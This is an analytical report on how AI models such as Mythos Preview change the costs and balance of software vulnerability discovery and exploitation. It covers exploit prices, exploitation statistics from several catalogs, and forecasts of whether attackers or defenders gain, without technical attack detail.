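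Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview searching for bugs in the operating system OpenBSD, which produced several dozen findings. If that means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 on average. People sometimes mistake the $20,000 total for the cost of a single bug. The run that found that bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

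The market price of an exploit differs from the cost of the work, because buyers also pay for secrecy, reliability and exclusive use. Pesoli and colleagues cite the prices that Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, advertised in 2024.

| Product | Amount | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| One finding from the OpenBSD search | At most $417–$833 | Computing |
| Crude Firefox exploit | About $2,000 | Computing |
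| Fix in the Firefox example | $882–$7,454 | Computing and experts' time, partly assumed |
| Chrome exploit | Up to $3 million | Exclusive, working access |
| iPhone exploit | $5–7 million | Exclusive, working access |

If models were making operational exploits cheap and plentiful, prices like these should fall. The 2024 prices are too old to show whether that has happened. Prices rose until then because vendors had made their products harder to attack.

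Companies also buy vulnerability reports legally through bounty programs. Google paid researchers more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, and in April 2026 it adjusted its Android and Chrome rewards to favor the most useful kinds of reports. Pesoli and colleagues expect unverified reports of suspected vulnerabilities to become nearly worthless, well-prepared fixes to gain value, and exploits that work against defended targets to remain a separate, expensive product.

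### The case that attackers gain more

An attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws and its developers have a 95% chance of fixing each one. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they had a 99% chance of fixing each flaw, that chance would still be 18%.

Attackers can also buy more attempts, while defenders who spend more on computing create more work for their reviewers. If the defenders in the Firefox example doubled their computing budget and got twice as many reports, they would need twice as many hours to check reports, fix bugs and review patches.

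Guo and colleagues list several asymmetries besides attackers' greater tolerance of failure. One is that attackers can also use most defensive tools, such as systems that find flaws, reproduce crashes or take compiled programs apart, so defenders can't easily gain an ability that attackers lack.

Defenders also need time to install a fix. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. AI already gives attackers the scale they mostly want, but it isn't yet reliable enough for defenders of critical systems.

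Cheaper attacks make more targets worth attacking. If an attack costs $2,000 and succeeds 5% of the time, it pays only against targets worth at least $40,000 to the attacker. If the cost falls to $50, that threshold falls to $1,000.

All of this depends on the doubtful assumptions that attackers can turn a flaw into a successful break-in and that a shortage of flaws is what limits them.

### Access, stealth and cheaper routes

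Attackers often break in by exploiting a vulnerability, but many don't need to. Pesoli and colleagues cite two surveys, published in 2025, of how attackers first got in. Verizon found that 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, 22% with stolen or misused passwords and other credentials, and 16% with phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving the attacker access. Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, ranked exploits first at 33%, with stolen credentials at 16% and email phishing at 14%.

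Someone who wants to tamper with a widely used software package might find it cheaper to steal a developer's password or recruit an insider than to develop a zero-day. An attacker who already has a cheap, reliable way in gains little from another. Pesoli and colleagues therefore argue that making flaws cheaper to find doesn't make attackers proportionally more capable.

If exploits become cheaper than stolen passwords, attackers will switch to exploits. A $2,000 exploit that works on 500 unpatched servers costs $4 per server and doesn't require tricking anyone.

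AI also makes other attack methods easier, so the mix of methods may not change much. In the first half of 2026, most AI-enabled attacks that Recorded Future (2026) observed used AI to improve existing methods and didn't run autonomously. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a tool for managing computers. Such a flaw normally helps only an attacker who already has the password, so even this attack probably depended on stolen credentials.

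Surveys of break-ins also miss some of the most capable attackers, because governments tend to use their best exploits sparingly and against targets that don't publish reports. The rarity of zero-days in ordinary break-ins therefore shows only that most attackers have cheaper options, not that zero-days are useless.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

VulnCheck checked the 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic against its list of exploited flaws and found that attackers had used two (0.45%). VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3%). Across all software, it counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period.

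VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* counted 432 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2025, when the overall share of published flaws that were exploited was 1.9%. The number has since risen by 15%, but the share has fallen because the number of published flaws rose faster. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) describes a similar pattern over a longer period, with published flaws up 105% on the year before and known exploited flaws up 37%.

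Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that CVE entries for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025, and that VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4%. That share would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws, but Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that draws on several catalogs, counted only 674 in the first eight months of the year. The true share in November was probably lower, or the 1.4% was still the midyear figure.

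Zero Day Clock advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so the number of entries grows even if software gets no worse. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that two large catalogers have also been filling in old records. It also reports that, according to the forecasters, urgent patching work has stayed flat.

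The two numbers in the ratio also often describe different flaws. VulnCheck counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, equal to about 1.8% of the year's CVE entries, but fewer than half of them were new. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers exploited 422 of the flaws published that year. The share exploited in 2025 can therefore be either 1% or 1.8%, both based on VulnCheck's data.

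The catalogs also give different counts of the flaws attackers have exploited. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* includes Flashpoint's count and that of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Google's count comes from Greig (2026), in *Google*.

| Catalog | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, as reported by Flashpoint | January–June | 82 |
| Flashpoint | January–June | 239 |
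| VulnCheck | January–June | 495 |
| Google | January–August | 141 |
| Zero Day Clock | January–August | 674 |

Google's figures are more worrying than VulnCheck's. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, already more than the 127 it counted in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, and the average for zero-days rose from 8 to 11, as Woollacott reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). If the zero-days are part of the larger count, the number of already public flaws exploited each month rose from about 2.5 to 7.

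Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to look for new flaws. Their example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI agent had discovered. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

Attackers were already exploiting more flaws before the strongest models appeared. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. VulnCheck's midyear data show no comparable jump in fast attacks. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck found about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, presumably for the same half of each year.

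### Whether the counts can settle the matter

Attackers have exploited two of Anthropic's 442 flaws, which is weak evidence that flaws found by AI are harmless. At a rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six, but they would exploit two or fewer by chance about one time in 20. Many of the 442 are also only a few months old, so attackers may still exploit more of them.

The sample is also skewed towards success, because a defender found these flaws first and usually reported them privately. A low rate of attacks may therefore show that the reports worked. Flaws that a criminal's model finds don't appear among Anthropic's entries.

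Some attacks never reach any catalog, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its figures may not include all zero-day exploitation. The catalogs also count flaws rather than victims, so a flaw attackers used once against one company counts as much as one used to break into thousands of servers.

The counts show that the sharp rise in newly found flaws hadn't caused an equal rise in newly exploited ones by the autumn of 2026. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September update were known to be under attack. But these counts measure what attackers have done, and attackers may be capable of much more.

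### A difficult 2026 and 2027

Timothée Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, expects defenders to win in the long run after a difficult 2026 and 2027. He notes that people used to examine only a small part of the world's code. Attackers and defenders searched separately and rarely found the same flaws, so attackers could keep using most of what they found. AI can search nearly all of it, and if defenders find and fix all the flaws, attackers will have no zero-days left.

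A simple calculation shows why software security might get worse before it gets better. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use any flaw they have found that defenders have not found and fixed.

| Share that each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half of what they find |
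|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 80% | 16 | 48 |
| 95% | 5 | 50 |

If defenders fix everything they find, the attackers' supply of usable flaws grows until each side finds half of all flaws, then shrinks, but it never shrinks if defenders fix only half of what they find. Chauvin's long-run prediction therefore depends on fixes keeping pace with discovery, and also on those fixes reaching users' machines.

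The calculation also assumes that the two sides search independently. Guo and colleagues suggest that AI's randomness might lead attackers and defenders to different flaws, which would favor attackers. Chauvin thinks people using the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which would favor defenders. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Chauvin's view, since both the Linux kernel's maintainers and Akrites have received many duplicate reports.

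Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier methods had found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. He reasons that serious flaws are often easy to spot once somebody reads the right code, with exceptions such as errors that depend on the exact timing of events. Nearly all of the 45 reports that curl received in November were rated low, which fits the estimate. Microsoft's monthly updates grew from about 100 flaws before June to 1,415 in October, which fits less well unless Microsoft is still working through code that nobody had searched before.

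The difficult period comes from owners' slowness to install updates. Each published patch reveals a flaw to attackers, and finding flaws faster produces more patches for owners to install. Chauvin also expects AI to let attackers exploit many more of the flaws that are already public. In 2025, about 4,000 new flaws were rated "critical", and CISA added around 240 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited. He attributes most of this 17-fold difference to attackers' lack of time, which AI would reduce.

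Pesoli and colleagues would attribute much of the same difference to attackers not needing more exploits. Someone with a stolen password has no reason to exploit another 4,000 flaws, however cheaply a model can do it. If Chauvin is right, the number of exploited flaws should start to catch up with the number of serious ones. It hadn't by September, when the number of published flaws was still growing much faster. But few criminals probably had access to a model as good as Mythos Preview by then, so this was an early test.

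### Conditions for a defender's advantage

Guo and colleagues say that, to take the advantage from attackers, defenders would need early access to new models, automatic ways to verify patches, and software that is secure by design. They also hope that with better law enforcement, attackers will face greater consequences for failed attacks. The patch tests described earlier show that automatic verification still misses many bad patches.

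In April 2026, Schneier described five unknowns that would decide who benefits, but he made no firm prediction. Some of those unknowns now have partial answers.

| Unknown | Why it matters | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| How well AI finds flaws without source code | If it does so well, attackers can search commercial products as easily as open-source ones | Agents triggered most of their assigned flaws in compiled programs |
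| How secure AI-written code will be | Secure new code would give defenders an enormous advantage | About 14% of agents' merged security changes in a 2025 sample raised a new warning |
| How quickly AI can write reliable patches and customers can install them | Delays leave attackers time to use each flaw | A third to almost half of test-passing patches failed stricter checks |
| How plentiful and subtle the remaining flaws are, and how well attackers coordinate | Rare, subtle flaws cost more to find and are worth more to those who find them | Mostly minor findings at curl, but growing totals elsewhere |
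| Whether attackers can manipulate defenders' AI systems | Automatic defenses could become a new way in | Still open |

Schneier thinks defenders will have the advantage in new software, because developers can have a model look for flaws before release. He is less confident about existing software. If AI can write patches and test them on a realistic copy of a customer's systems, defenders will benefit there too. If it can find flaws but not reliably fix them, attackers will concentrate on old software, and defenders will have to block malicious inputs before they reach that software.

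An attacker can spread the cost of finding a flaw by using it against many targets. Defenders can spread their costs too if they share their findings and patches, but otherwise each has to pay for its own search. Schneier expects that even if defenders gain the advantage on software flaws, attackers will turn to the people who use the software.

### Removing flaws faster than new code adds them

Each prediction of a long-run advantage for defenders assumes that they remove flaws faster than developers add them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a model could find, and its developers add five a month and fix eight. They would clear the backlog in about 33 months. If AI doubled the amount of new code without making it safer, they would add ten a month and still fix eight, so the backlog would grow by two a month. If a model caught 60% of the new flaws before release, four a month would get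 through, and the developers would clear the backlog in 25 months.

Nobody has good figures for both how fast developers create flaws and how fast people find them. CVE entries record when flaws are reported, not when they are created, so this year's record number could reflect either worse code or a better search of old code. Dontje attributes most of the increase to old code in widely used products. She expects the numbers to level off and then fall once developers have fixed the old flaws and made AI checks routine. That would happen only if the checks catch most of the flaws in the much larger amount of code now written with AI.

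### Vendors, volunteers and unmaintained software

Large vendors are the most likely to gain an advantage. They can pay for models and reviewers, test fixes on their own systems and decide when to release them. Dontje says the pressure on them is manageable for now. Their main weakness is the patch gap. Rosendahl reports that about a third of the flaws newly listed as exploited in 2026 date from 2025 or earlier, and takes this as a sign that owners are slow to install fixes.

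Volunteer projects have a fixed number of hours, whatever a model costs. A maintainer with five spare hours a week has 260 a year. On the assumptions in the Firefox example, that is enough for 14 to 47 fixes if the maintainer checks the reports, or 32 to 87 if the finder does. Making that many fixes would leave no time for anything else the project needs. These projects could still become safer, because most have a limited amount of old code to search. But that would require somebody else to do much of the checking or pay for more maintainers.

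Unmaintained software includes abandoned libraries and the software in many internet-connected cameras, routers and industrial machines. Some of these devices can't accept updates. Even a perfect patch written by a model would have nobody to merge it and often no way to reach users. Better discovery of flaws can even do harm, because publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, while keeping it secret leaves owners unaware of the danger. Owners can replace a vulnerable device, disconnect it from the internet or filter its network traffic. Until they do, the device becomes easier to attack as exploit writing improves.
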